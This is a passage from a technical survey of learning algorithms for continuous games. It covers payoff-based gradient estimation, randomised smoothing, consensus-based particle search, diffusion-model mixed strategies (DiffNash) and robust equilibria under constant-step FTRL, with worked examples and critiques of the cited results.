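Bervoets and colleagues allow nonconvex costs but require that, whatever the others do, each player's cost falls up to a single best response and rises after it. The cost 1 − exp(−(x − 1)²) meets this condition although it is concave far from x = 1. Under this condition, a zero slope at a positive action implies a best response, so poor local minima are not a problem for the rule. They would be a problem in the sine game, where a player's cost can have two minima. Bervoets and colleagues also assume that if one player's action hurts another, the second player's action hurts the first, and likewise for benefits.

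Under these assumptions, if play converges to a point at all, that point is a Nash equilibrium. Convergence itself takes more structure, and Bervoets and colleagues prove it with probability one in three classes:

- **Strategic complements.** Here a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the players it affects. Play converges to a stable equilibrium if everyone would want to move up from zero.
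- **Local ordinal potentials.** Some function has a slope in each player's action with the same sign as the slope of that player's cost. If the rest points are isolated, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.
- **Rosen's concave games.** These have convex costs and satisfy a weighted form of strict monotonicity. Play converges to the unique equilibrium if there is one.

To rule out unstable equilibria, the first two results also assume that the players cannot be split into two groups where players affect only those in the other group. A two-player game violates this assumption. Both players' noise then contains the same product z₁z₂, so it always pushes their actions in the same direction. If an equilibrium is unstable only when one action rises and the other falls, the noise may never dislodge play from it. Three players who all affect each other avoid this problem. With strategic complements,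 Bervoets and colleagues show that play avoids linearly unstable equilibria even without the assumption.

### Four measurements and an aggregator

Rules that use only a player's own costs are uncoupled, so their smooth versions cannot reach some equilibria, such as the one in the saddle game. Tatarenko and Hacker (2025), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs*, reach such equilibria by letting players exchange a little information. Each player's cost is quadratic in everyone's actions and convex in the player's own, but the game need not be monotone. Each player may also have linear equality constraints that involve the others' actions. Tatarenko and Hacker assume that a generalised Nash equilibrium exists, where no player can gain by changing its own action within its constraints.

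Without constraints, the method minimises the sum of the squared own-gradients, R(x) = ‖F(x)‖². For quadratic costs, F is linear up to a constant, so R is a convex quadratic function even if the game is not monotone. Its minimum is zero, and it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with μ twice the square of the smallest positive singular value of the Jacobian. In the saddle game, R = (x + y)² + (4x + y)² and μ ≈ 0.97. With constraints, R also includes their squared violations, and the player also learns a multiplier for each constraint.

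Minimising R from cost values is harder than estimating a slope, because it requires the slope of a squared slope. Hence the four measurements. In the case of one variable per player, everyone draws two independent standard normal numbers ηᵢ and ξᵢ. All players then play x − sη and x + sη, followed by the same two profiles shifted by rξ, where s and r are fixed probe sizes. From the first pair, player i computes

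a = [cᵢ(x + sη) − cᵢ(x − sη)] / (2s),

and it computes b in the same way from the second pair. For a quadratic cost, a is exactly the slope of cᵢ along η, which mixes the player's own slope with the effects of the others' actions. Multiplying a² by ½(ηᵢ² − 1) removes the others' part on average, because ηᵢ² has mean 1 and ηᵢ⁴ has mean 3, and it leaves the square of the player's own slope. The quantity

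qᵢ = ½(ηᵢ² − 1)(b² − a²)/r

therefore estimates how fast the player's squared slope changes along ξ.

No player can minimise R alone, because R depends on how a player's action changes the others' slopes. Each player therefore sends qᵢ to an aggregator, which returns the total S, and the player moves against S·ξᵢ. If there are constraints, each player also sends the measured change in its squared violation and receives the total of these changes. Players never reveal their actions or cost functions, but they must probe at the same time and follow the common direction even when it temporarily raises their own cost.

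These estimates are unbiased for any probe sizes, because finite differences are exact for quadratic functions. With steps g/t, the expected value of R after round t is at most about (1 − μg/t) times its previous value, plus an error of order 1/t². If g > 1/μ, R tends to zero with probability one, by the Robbins–Siegmund lemma, and its expected value shrinks like 1/t. Play also converges to a single generalised equilibrium rather than drifting along the set of equilibria. Along that set, the updates are only mean-zero noise, with squared sizes that have a finite sum, so they add up to a finite random displacement.

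Tatarenko and Hacker assume that players observe their costs exactly. Independent noise of equal variance in the four measurements would not bias qᵢ, because it raises a² and b² by the same amount on average, but it would sharply increase the variance. With s = r = 0.05, as in their experiment, noise of standard deviation 0.01 makes the error in (b² − a²)/r about eight times the slope a. Since quadratic costs produce no bias, players with noisy measurements should use larger probes.

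In the experiment, two players with two variables each ran the method for 10,000 rounds and approached the equilibrium, though more slowly than with exact gradients. The test was easy because all the multipliers started at zero, their correct value. The constants g were also at most 0.015, while the theorem requires more than about 75 in this game. The approach does not extend to inequality constraints, because minimising R then becomes a non-convex problem for which descent guarantees only a stationary point.

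### Randomised smoothing when costs have kinks

*Potentiality-Based Smoothed Randomized Stochastic Gradient Schemes for Solving Nonconvex Nonsmooth Games* (Xiao, 2026) addresses costs that are neither convex nor smooth. A motivating example is a firm whose cost function has a downward kink because its production cost per unit drops once output passes a threshold.

Randomised smoothing replaces a cost h(x) with its average over a ball of radius η around x. The average has a gradient even where h has a kink, and two cost values suffice to estimate it. For d variables and a random direction w of length 1, the vector

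(d/(2η))·[h(x + ηw) − h(x − ηw)]·w

has exactly the gradient of the smoothed cost as its mean. Smoothing thus moves the bias from the estimate into the problem, because players learn without bias in a slightly different game.

The variance in Xiao's method stays bounded only because both measurements use the same random outcome, such as the same draw of market demand. If costs change by at most L per unit of distance, the mean squared length of the estimate is at most about 40L²d, however small η is. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each measurement would add d²σ²/(2η²). With d = 10, L = 1, σ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 400 and the noise would add 5,000. A firm can replay the same outcome in a simulation but usually not in a real market.

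Xiao's crucial assumption, called potentiality, is that the game has an exact potential P. If the costs are smooth, simultaneous gradient play is stochastic gradient descent on P, so it avoids the cycles that trap gradient methods in other games. Xiao also assumes that the nonsmooth part of each player's cost depends only on that player's own action. Smoothing that part separately for each player keeps the game a potential game, which the Moreau envelope does not always do.

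In each round, every player estimates the gradient of its smoothed private part from cost pairs and the gradient of the shared smooth part from samples, so the method is only partly payoff-based. The player then averages a batch of these estimates, takes a step and returns to the nearest feasible action. The method outputs the profile from a randomly chosen round, so the guarantee does not cover the last round's profile.

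The method needs of the order of

L⁴d^(3/2)N³ / (ηε⁴)

samples for N players with at most d variables each to bring the expected residual of the smoothed game down to ε. The residual is the length of a projected gradient step divided by the step size, and it is zero exactly at first-order equilibria. Halving ε takes 16 times as many samples, halving η takes twice as many, and doubling the number of players takes 8 times as many. If the costs are smooth from the start, the order is N²/ε⁴.

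The resulting point is not generally a Nash equilibrium. For smooth games, Xiao obtains a Nash equilibrium if P is pseudoconvex, which means that any point satisfying the first-order condition minimises P. For costs with kinks, the target is a Clarke–Nash equilibrium, where for each player some mixture of the slopes around the point satisfies the first-order condition. This can be weaker than a first-order equilibrium. Suppose a firm sells at a price of 1.5, and its production costs 2 per unit up to the first unit and 1 per unit beyond that. Its net cost rises at rate 0.5 until output x reaches 1, then falls at rate 0.5. An equal mixture of these slopes is zero, so x = 1 is a Clarke–Nash equilibrium, although any other output would give the firm a lower net cost.

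Xiao proves that an equilibrium of the smoothed game satisfies the Clarke–Nash condition of the original game up to an error of order η, assuming that the set of slopes changes gradually within distance η of the output. This set jumps at a kink, so for piecewise-linear costs like the firm's, the result applies only if the output is more than η from every kink. Without the assumption, a weaker result still holds, in which the mixture may include slopes from anywhere within distance η of the output.

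Xiao also allows biased gradients, which arise when a player's cost depends on the solution of another problem that the player can solve only approximately. If the bias in round k is at most βₖ, the stated sample bounds require the βₖ² to have a finite sum, and a bias of 1/k^0.6 satisfies this. The proof's error bound contains the average of the βₖ² over all rounds, so the residual still goes to zero if the bias does, only more slowly, while a constant bias leaves a residual proportional to its size.

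## Populations of candidate actions: particle search and mixed strategies

A payoff-based player that tests only actions close to its current one can estimate the local slope of its cost, but following that slope can lead to a poor local minimum. If the player can query its cost many times per round, it can instead compare candidate actions scattered widely. Consensus-based optimisation does this to find a pure equilibrium, with each player's candidates converging to a single action. In a game with only mixed equilibria, the candidates must stay spread out because their distribution represents the player's mixed strategy.

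### Consensus-based search

Chenchene, Huang and Qiu (2024), in *A consensus-based algorithm for non-convex multiplayer games*, adapt a gradient-free method for minimising one function. Each player keeps N candidate actions, called particles. In every round, each player

1. announces the mean of its particles;
2. computes the cost cᵢ of each of its particles Xᵢ against the other players' means;
3. forms the consensus point v = Σᵢ wᵢXᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with weights wᵢ = exp(−αcᵢ);
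4. moves every particle to Xᵢ − λh(Xᵢ − v) + σ√h·(Xᵢ − v)ξᵢ, where h is the time step and ξᵢ is a standard normal number, drawn afresh for each coordinate.

The λ term pulls the particles together. The random term lets them explore, and its size is proportional to their distance from v, so it fades as they converge.

The parameter α controls how strongly the average favours low-cost particles. As α grows, −(1/α) log(average of exp(−αc)) tends to the lowest cost in the region the particles occupy, by the Laplace principle. If a single action attains that cost, v tends to that action. With a small α, v can have a higher cost than every particle. Suppose the cost is 10(1 − cos 10t) + t², which has its minimum at t = 0 and a slightly higher valley near t = 0.63, and there is one particle in each. With α = 1, v is 0.25, near the top of the hill between them, where the cost is about 18. With α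 = 10, v is 0.012 and the cost there is 0.07.

### What the theorem covers

Chenchene and colleagues make four assumptions, none of which involves convexity or derivatives:

- The costs are continuous and bounded, and the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.
- Each player always has exactly one best response. It stays in a bounded region and moves by at most κ per unit of change in the others' actions.
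- A player's cost rises at some minimum rate near its best response and stays a fixed amount above the minimum farther away.
- Costs close to a best response are close to the minimum, uniformly over the others' actions.

Let V(t) be the mean squared distance of the particles from equilibrium, summed over players. For any accuracy ε, if 2λ > σ², κ is small enough, α is large enough and the starting distribution reaches every possible best response, then

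V(t) ≤ V(0)·exp(−(2λ − σ²)t/2)

until V falls to ε. The pull reduces squared distances at rate 2λ and the noise increases them at rate σ². The proof gives up half of the difference to cover the error in the consensus point.

The theorem requires κ to be below a limit that is always less than 1/(16√M) for M players, or 0.031 for four players. When κ is that small, exact simultaneous best responses would shrink the distance to equilibrium by a factor of more than 16 per round. The theorem therefore covers only players who barely affect one another, and the hard part is minimising each player's own non-convex cost. Chenchene and colleagues give an example that meets all four assumptions, but with four players its κ is 0.054, so the theorem does not cover it.

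The theorem also describes only the limit of infinitely many particles in continuous time. *Well-posedness and mean-field limit estimate* (Huang and Warnett, 2025) proves that, up to any fixed time, the N-particle system stays within C/√N of this limit on average, provided that the starting distribution has enough finite moments, as a normal distribution does. The constant C does not depend on N, but it may depend on α, the length of the run and the other parameters. For minimising a single function on a bounded domain, *Uniform-in-time weak propagation of chaos for consensus-based optimization* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhou, 2025) proves a bound of order 1/N on the error in average quantities, and this bound does not grow with time.

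### The oscillating-cost test

Chenchene and colleagues test the algorithm on four players with costs

½(aₘxₘ − the others' total − bₘ)² + R(xₘ − xₘ*), where R(t) = 10(1 − cos 10t) + t²

and x* is the equilibrium of the quadratic part. The added term R creates valleys about 0.63 apart with hills of height 20 between them. Each player had 40 particles, drawn with variance 5 around a point up to 3 units from its equilibrium action, and each run lasted 100 rounds. With α = 10⁷, V reached about 10⁻⁹. With α = 10⁻⁶ it fell at first and soon stalled. The pull λ changed the speed but not the final accuracy. Varying N between 4 and 4,000 made little difference, except that the method failed at the very smallest values.

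The theorem does not cover this success, because the costs are unbounded and best responses jump from valley to valley. In most runs, however, each round moved a particle halfway to the consensus point and added noise of only about 0.1% of that distance, so the search relied almost entirely on the particles' initial spread.

Chenchene and colleagues also call x* the unique equilibrium, but it is not always unique in the range they allow, aₘ > 4. If every aₘ is 5, the profile in which all players are about 0.62 above x* is another Nash equilibrium. Each player's cost there is 1.18, and moving alone to the central valley would raise it to at least 1.69.

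### The oligopoly experiments

In the second set of experiments, four firms each choose quantities of d goods. The price of a good is (100 − 0.001q)², where q is the total output of all the other goods plus four times the total output of that good. Chenchene and colleagues drew the equilibrium quantities between 0 and 10 and set the production costs to match.

Dimension was the main obstacle. As d rose from 2 to 20, the number of particles needed for an error of 10⁻⁹ grew exponentially. This is because if a tenth of the particles are close to the best response in any one coordinate, one in 100 is close in two coordinates and one in 100,000 in five. With 1,000 particles, α = 10³ gave an error of 10⁻¹⁰ for two goods, but five goods required α = 10⁵.

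The form of the noise mattered only when the pull λ was weak. In the rule above, the noise in each coordinate scales with the distance in that coordinate. An alternative scales it with the total distance, which raises the noise term in the decay rate from σ² to dσ², where d is the number of coordinates. With five goods and σ = 1, the decay rate is 10 for the coordinate-wise version and 6 for the alternative at λ = 5.5, but 100 and 96 at λ = 50.5. In 20 runs with 10,000 particles, the coordinate-wise version was faster at the smaller λ, and the two were about equal at the larger.

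Although the game is formally non-convex, the costs become non-convex only when a firm makes thousands of units, far from where the particles were. The experiment does show that the limit on κ is not necessary. Each firm's best response falls by half of any rise in the others' total output, so κ is 0.87. Exact simultaneous best responses would overshoot and diverge, but moving only halfway each round damps the overshoot.

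### When one player moves first

*Consensus-Based Optimization for Saddle Point Problems* (2022) proved convergence in the many-particle limit for two-player zero-sum games with a pure equilibrium. Borghi, Huang and Qiu (2024), in *A particle consensus approach to solving nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems*, do not require such an equilibrium because they aim to solve the sequential game, in which one player commits to x to minimise the worst case over y and the other then chooses y. Each x-particle has its own consensus point for y, which approximates the best reply to that x.

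For f = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy on the whole plane, the solution of this problem is x = 0 with any y, since any other x lets the maximiser raise f without limit. None of these points is a Nash equilibrium, because for any fixed y the minimiser can lower f by moving away from x = 0. The particles found a solution in this game and in the game of Hsieh and colleagues, where a stable cycle traps gradient methods. The convergence theorem assumes a unique solution and bounded f, so it does not cover the quartic example. Huang and Warnett (2026) give the C/√N bound for this version in a later paper on min-max problems, again up to a fixed time.

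### Particles that make up a mixed strategy

The chase game has no pure equilibrium, so particles that all agree on one action per player cannot be at an equilibrium. In the game's mixed equilibrium, player 2 stays at 0 and player 1 plays each end with probability 1/2.

*A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2020) uses particles to represent the mixed strategy itself. Each particle has a position, which moves down the gradient of the player's expected cost, and a probability weight, which grows when the particle does better than average. In the chase game, player 1's particles to the right of player 2 slide to +1, and those to the left slide to −1. Suppose player 2 is at y and player 1's mean is m, both near 0. The position rule gives dy/dt = −2(y − m), and the weight rule gives dm/dt = −2y, because the end nearer to player 2 loses weight.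 The eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.73i, so play spirals into the mixed equilibrium.

This calculation covers only one small game. More generally, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove global convergence to an approximate equilibrium for a related method that adds random noise to the particles. *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Wang and Chizat, 2022) gives a method with proximal steps for both weights and positions. It converges to the exact equilibrium at an exponential rate, but only from starting points close enough to it and under non-degeneracy conditions.

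For symmetric games with very many players, *Particle system approximation of Nash equilibria in large games* (2025) also uses particles, but to approximate the equilibrium of the limiting game with infinitely many players.

### DiffNash

A finite list of particles covers a high-dimensional action set poorly, so recent methods train a generative model to produce the actions. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses a mixture of normal distributions whose parameters the players learn. *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an action in small denoising steps. Such a model can put probability on several separate regions of the action set.

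DiffNash updates the strategies by mirror descent. If π is a player's current density over actions and C(a) is the expected cost of action a against the opponent's current strategy, the new density is proportional to

π(a)·exp(−C(a)/η).

In the chase game with η = 1 and uniform starting densities, symmetry keeps both players' means at 0. Each round multiplies player 1's density by exp(x²) and player 2's by exp(−y²). After ten rounds, player 1's actions are on average about 0.06 from the nearer end of the interval, and player 2's have a standard deviation of 0.22 around 0. The two densities converge to the mixed equilibrium.

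Diffusion models are normally trained on samples from the target distribution, but those samples are not available here. Wang and colleagues instead draw actions from the current model, estimate each action's cost C(a) from a batch of opponent actions, and weight the action by exp(−C(a)/η) in the training loss. They prove that the exact minimiser of this loss reproduces the mirror-descent update. They derive a similar loss for fictitious play, where C is the cost against the average of the opponent's past strategies and η shrinks over time.

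Generating an action takes 20 calls to the network, so DiffNash also reuses old opponent actions, weighting each by how much more or less likely it has become. Computing the exact likelihood ratio takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues replace the log-likelihoods with a standard lower bound and prove that one network call gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the bounds. The weight is the exponential of that estimate, so it is biased. If the estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1, the average weight is about 65% too high. Capping the weights limits such errors but adds its own bias.

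### What the experiments measured

The main measure is the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. The table gives the average gap over five runs, and smaller is better. DeepFP (Kamra et al., 2019) trains ordinary neural networks by fictitious play. Neural mirror descent uses the DiffNash update with a normal distribution in place of the diffusion model. *DiffFP* (2025) trains diffusion models by fictitious play.

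| Game | DeepFP | Neural mirror descent | DiffFP | DiffNash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1, one guard | 246 | 217 | 493 | 80 |
| Forest 1, three guards | 373 | 315 | 741 | 122 |
| Forest 2, one guard | 330 | 314 | 358 | 264 |
| Forest 2, three guards | 687 | 500 | 822 | 301 |
| Forest 3, five guards | 566 | 761 | 801 | 528 |
| Forest 4, five guards | 777 | 1,141 | 823 | 623 |
| Symmetric Blotto, 6 battlefields | 6.85 | 6.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
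| Symmetric Blotto, 10 battlefields | 9.53 | 7.23 | 1.51 | 1.72 |
| Radial-band Blotto, 6 battlefields | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Radial-band Blotto, 10 battlefields | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 0.53 |

In the forest game, a defender places guards in a circular forest while an attacker chooses where the same number of loggers will stop. Loggers walk in from the edge, cut down the trees around them and incur a penalty if they pass near a guard. Moving a guard slightly rarely changes who gets caught, so the defender's gradient is almost always zero. DiffFP gets stuck because it follows that gradient, whereas DiffNash doesn't need it because it only compares payoffs.

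Wang and colleagues report an average gap over the six forest settings that is 35.6% smaller than that of DeepFP, the baseline with the smallest average gap. Against the best baseline in each setting, the reduction ranges from 7% to 63%. The remaining gaps are large. In forest 4, the attacker's best response to the learned defender takes about 660 trees, while the defender's best response to the learned attacker limits the attacker to about 38, so the equilibrium value could be anywhere between the two. The true gaps are probably larger, because the evolutionary search used to estimate the best responses, with 50 candidates and 20 generations, can miss better ones.

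In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a budget among battlefields and wins those where it commits more. The reported 24.7% reduction relative to DiffFP is the average over four settings, and all of it comes from the radial-band games, whose payoffs Wang and colleagues designed to have a known equilibrium. DiffFP did slightly better in both symmetric games. In those two games, a specialised solver reaches a gap below 10⁻¹³ on a grid of allocations, but it needs exact best responses, which are unavailable in most games with continuous actions.

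Much of DiffNash's advantage in the forest comes from training on a few of the player's own old actions. Mirror descent multiplies the current density, so an action that the model has stopped producing cannot regain weight. DiffNash therefore takes about 1% of each training batch from the player's old actions once its strategy has narrowed. In forest 2 with three guards, removing these actions raised the gap from 301 to 797, worse than every baseline except DiffFP. Reusing the opponent's old actions hardly affected the gap and mainly saved computation, cutting network calls by about a third in a test on a Cournot game with 30 markets.

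### Guarantees, queries and errors

In zero-sum games, exact mirror descent with suitable step sizes provably brings the average strategies to equilibrium. These are averages of probability distributions, not of actions. With exact updates, biased cost estimates raise the Nash gap of the averages by at most 4δ if every estimate is within δ of the true cost. No theorem covers the errors of the trained networks, which carry over from round to round. In games that are not zero-sum, even exact updates may not converge to a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues tested one such game, a forest game, and DiffNash had the lowest average gap over three runs.

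Both algorithms need a simulator, or opponents who keep their actions fixed while a player tries many of its own. In the oscillating-cost test, each player made 40 cost queries per round and 4,000 in total, all against the other players' current mean. DiffNash evaluates 256 of a player's own actions against 128 opponent actions in each training step. With 20 steps per round and 2,000 rounds, each player needs about 1.3 billion cost evaluations.

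The effect of measurement noise on consensus-based search depends on α. Chenchene and colleagues analyse exact costs, but the effect of independent normal noise with standard deviation s can be calculated directly. The noise multiplies each weight by a random factor whose mean is the same for every particle, so with infinitely many particles the consensus point does not change. With finitely many, only about a fraction exp(−α²s²) of the particles remain effective, which is 37% when αs = 1 and about 0.01% when αs = 3. At α = 10⁷, noise of 10⁻⁶ would be enough for the measurement with the most favourable random error to determine the consensus point. A noisy problem therefore needs either a smaller α, which reduces accuracy, or repeated measurements of every particle.

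## Noise that does not fade and payoffs that shift

Most of the guarantees under noise so far rely on shrinking step sizes, which make later errors count for less. In practice, many learners keep the step size constant because this is easier to tune and speeds up learning, but then the effect of the noise never fades. The game may also differ slightly from the one that the players or the analyst had in mind. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) connects these two problems by proving that noisy players with a constant step size can settle at an equilibrium if it stays in place under every small change of the game.

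### Equilibria that stay put when the game changes

A definition of robustness must say when two games are close, and it is not enough for their costs to be close. Suppose a single player chooses x in [0, 1] and has cost x, so its best action is 0. Adding ε·exp(−2x/ε) to the cost changes it by at most ε everywhere, but the slope at 0 drops from 1 to −1 and the best action moves to about 0.35ε. Lotidis and colleagues show that arbitrarily small changes in costs can dislodge any equilibrium of any game.

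They therefore compare slopes, counting two games as within ε of each other if their own-gradient fields differ by less than ε at every profile. A local Nash equilibrium x* is robust if, for some ε > 0, it is also a local Nash equilibrium of every game within ε. The definition uses local equilibria so that it makes sense without convex costs. This condition is much stricter than the essential equilibrium that Wu and Jiang introduced in 1962, which requires only that every nearby game have some equilibrium nearby.

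Robust equilibria have a simple geometric description. An equilibrium x* is robust exactly when there is a constant m > 0 such that

F(x*)·z ≥ m‖z‖ for every feasible direction z,

where a feasible direction is one that leads from x* into the set of profiles. These are the "sharp" equilibria from the analysis of dual averaging, where any feasible move raises the mover's cost to first order. The largest possible m is also the tolerance. If the slopes change by less than m, the inequality still holds with a smaller constant, while a slightly larger change in the worst direction breaks it.

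For example, let two players choose x and y in [0, 1] with costs

c₁ = x − 2x² + xy and c₂ = 2y − xy.

The profiles form a square with (0, 0) at the bottom left. From that corner the players can move only right, up or somewhere in between, so the feasible directions fill a quarter-turn. The vector F(0, 0) = (1, 2) lies strictly inside this quarter-turn and stays there if tilted slightly. The corner is therefore robust, and its tolerance m is 1, the smaller of the two slopes. It is only a local Nash equilibrium, because player 1's cost is concave and player 1 could lower it from 0 to −1 by jumping to x = 1.

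Halfway along the bottom edge, player 1 can move left as well as right, so F must point straight up at an equilibrium there. Even a slight sideways tilt gives player 1 a reason to move along the edge. Inside the square every direction is feasible, so F must be zero, and adding any nonzero constant to a player's slope moves the equilibrium. In the two-firm market, raising firm 1's unit cost from 1 to 1.1 moves the equilibrium from (3, 3) to about (2.93, 3.03). In general, a small constant change d in the slopes moves an interior equilibrium by about −J⁻¹d, where J is the Jacobian, so the equilibrium can move far if J is nearly singular.

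In a robust equilibrium, every player must therefore be at a corner of its action set, so a game has none if any player chooses from a disc, which has no corners. Lotidis and colleagues list several classes in which almost every game has robust equilibria, including routing games in which each traveller takes a single route and Cournot markets in which firms have little influence on the price. Such a firm either gains on every unit or loses on every unit, so it sells either as much as it can or nothing.

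### Follow the regularised leader

Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) has the same form as dual averaging, in which each player acts on a running total of its gradient steps. The "leader" is the action that looks best so far, and the regulariser keeps the player from moving straight to it. Lotidis and colleagues keep the step size γ constant.

The main theorem assumes compact convex action sets and costs with continuous derivatives. The noise must have mean zero given the past and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any δ > 0 and any strongly convex regulariser, play converges to x* with probability at least 1 − δ if x* is robust, γ is small enough and play starts close enough to x*.

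The reason is the same as for sharp equilibria under shrinking steps. While play stays near x*, the slopes lower the total along each feasible direction by at least γct in t rounds, for some c > 0, whereas the accumulated noise is only of order γ√t.

In the corner game, suppose the regulariser is ½z², the step size is 0.1 and the noise in each slope is normal with standard deviation 1. Let player 1's total start at −0.375, so that it plays 0. While the total stays below 0.125, player 1's slope is at least 0.5. The probability that noise ever lifts a total with this drift by the 0.5 needed to reach 0.125 is at most

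exp(−2 × slope × rise / (γσ²)) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

Halving the step size squares this probability. On all other runs, player 1 plays exactly 0 from some round on, and so does player 2, whose slope is at least 1 everywhere. If the noise lifts player 1's total well above 0.25, player 1's slope turns negative and play will probably move to (1, 0), which is also robust.

A constant bias smaller than m does not keep play away from x*, although constant bias usually keeps play some distance from an equilibrium. Players with such a bias behave as if they were in a nearby game, and x* is a robust equilibrium of that game too. If player 1 always reads its slope 0.5 too low, it still measures an average slope of 0.5 at the corner. The bias only shrinks the range of x from which player 1 is pushed back to 0. When y = 0, that range shrinks from x < 0.25 to x < 0.125.

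The theorem extends to players who see only their own cost each round and estimate slopes from that single value, with probes of size 1/t^p. Lotidis and colleagues prove local convergence with a constant step for 0 < p < ½. In this range, the drift grows in proportion to t, faster than both the accumulated bias, which is of order t^(1−p), and the accumulated noise, which is of order t^(p+1/2). The biases sum to infinity, which violates the general conditions for variationally stable equilibria.

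How fast play converges depends on the regulariser, at least when linear constraints define the action sets and the regulariser is a sum of one-variable terms. With ½z² for each variable, play reaches x* exactly after finitely many rounds. With z log z, the distance to x* shrinks geometrically, and with −2√z it shrinks like 1/t². Diminishing steps also work, but more slowly. For example, a player might use z log z to choose between two options, one of which costs 1 more than the other. Without noise, constant steps of 0.1 make the worse option e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the better one after 1,000 rounds, while steps of 0.1/t make it about half as likely.

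### Equilibria where noisy play cannot settle

Lotidis and colleagues prove that FTRL with a constant step converges to an interior equilibrium with probability zero from any start, if the errors are independent draws from one distribution that varies in every direction. For the actions to converge to an interior point, the changes in the totals would have to shrink to zero, but every round adds γ times a fresh error. The argument applies to each player separately, so play cannot converge to an equilibrium where even one player's action is interior.

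The evidence on equilibria that are on the boundary but not robust is one example with a single player. The player's cost on [0, 1] is ¾x^(4/3), so the slope x^(1/3) vanishes at the best action, 0. With standard normal noise and γ < 1, play converges to 0 with probability zero under the regulariser x log x and with probability one under −2√x.

To see why, write the running total as −z, so that play converges to 0 if z grows without limit. Under x log x, the slope at height z is exp(−(z + 1)/3), which fades so quickly that z behaves like a random walk without drift and keeps coming back. Under −2√x, the slope is z^(−2/3). By a criterion that John Lamperti published in 1960, z grows without limit if its drift per round stays above about γ²/(2z) when z is large. The drift under −2√x is γz^(−2/3), which meets this condition.

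Lotidis and colleagues conclude that robustness is essentially necessary for convergence that does not depend on the regulariser. They prove this for interior equilibria, but no general theorem covers non-robust equilibria on the boundary.

### How far play strays with a constant step

A player that never settles may still spend nearly all its time close to equilibrium. The simplest case is a single player with cost x²/2 whose slope measurements have independent noise of standard deviation σ. Its update is x ← (1 − γ)x + γ·noise, so each round changes the variance v of its action to (1 − γ)²v + γ²σ². In the long run the variance stops changing, which gives

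v = γσ²/(2 − γ).

With σ = 1, a smaller step makes play more accurate but slower.

| Step size γ | Long-run standard deviation | Rounds to halve the average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 69 |

If the noise is normal, the long-run distribution is also normal. Therefore, at γ = 0.1, the player is more than 0.69 from its optimum in about one round in 370, no matter how long it has been learning.

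Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, prove similar results for FTRL in strongly monotone games, where (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ μ‖x − y‖² for some μ > 0. Let K be the regulariser's minimum curvature, B the greatest length of F, and σ² a bound on the mean squared noise. Define

r₀² = γ(σ² + B²)/(μK).

For any r > r₀, play that starts farther than r from the equilibrium first comes within r after an expected number of rounds of at most

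V₀ / (μγ(r² − r₀²)),

where V₀ is the Fenchel coupling at the start, which is half the squared distance for an interior start under the regulariser ½‖z‖². If play starts within r, the expected time until it is next there is also finite, with V₀ + μγr² in the numerator. So play returns infinitely often.

Concentration also requires that the equilibrium be interior and that the noise have a smooth component that can push play in any direction. The distribution of play then converges to a single long-run distribution, and the share of rounds spent within r of the equilibrium is at least 1 − r₀²/r², as long as all profiles within r are interior.

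These bounds are loose. For the cost x²/2 on [−1, 1] with γ = 0.1 and σ = 1, μ, K and B all equal 1, so r₀ is 0.45. The theorem gives at most 100 rounds to get from 1 to within 0.5 of the optimum, which takes seven rounds without noise. It also guarantees that play is within 0.9 of the optimum at least 75% of the time, while the true share is above 99.9%. Part of the slack comes from the B² term, which remains even without noise. The corresponding bound in continuous time has no B² term.

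For projected gradient play, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, in *Invariance and Concentration Properties of Gradient-based Learning in Games*, need no assumption about the shape of the noise. They compare two copies of play that start at different profiles and receive the same random errors. In the one-variable case the errors cancel in the difference between the copies, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ per round, so play forgets where it started. In a strongly monotone game with N players, the mean squared distance between the copies is multiplied by at most

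1 − 2γμ + γ²NL

per round, where L bounds how fast each player's noisy slope changes from profile to profile. If γ < 2μ/(NL), the distribution of play converges geometrically to a single long-run distribution. At most a share γNG²/(2μr²) of that distribution lies farther than r from the equilibrium, where G² bounds the mean square of each player's noisy slope.

The simulations used a game in which one player minimises x² − y² + xy and the other maximises it, with 100,000 runs of 1,000 rounds for each setting. Play concentrated more tightly around the origin when the steps and the noise were smaller. Ignoring the limits on the actions, the root-mean-square distance from the origin is σ√(2γ/(4 − 5γ)), where γ is the step size and σ the noise level. This gives 0.12 for the smallest step and noise tested (0.1 and 0.5) and 0.82 for the largest (0.5 and 1). A step of 0.5 exceeds the theorem's limit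 of 0.4 for this game, but without noise, play would be stable for steps up to 0.8.

### A monotone game in which play drifts away

Concentration can fail if the game is monotone but not strongly monotone. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with the costs c₁ = xy and c₂ = −xy. Without noise, play in continuous time circles the origin at a constant distance. Noise of strength σ in each slope adds 2σ² per unit of time to the mean squared distance, which therefore grows without bound.

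The expected time for play to get closer to the equilibrium than it started is infinite. If it were a finite T, the squared distance at that time would on average exceed the initial squared distance by 2σ²T, which is impossible because play is closer by then. Play does eventually get closer with probability one, because its distance from the equilibrium evolves as it would for a purely random motion in the plane. However, play has no long-run distribution.

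Constant steps do worse, because gradient play on this game then spirals outwards even without noise. Each round multiplies the mean squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + γ² and adds 2γ²σ². With γ = 0.1 and σ = 1, play that starts at the equilibrium has a root-mean-square distance from it of about 1.8 after 100 rounds and 205 after 1,000.

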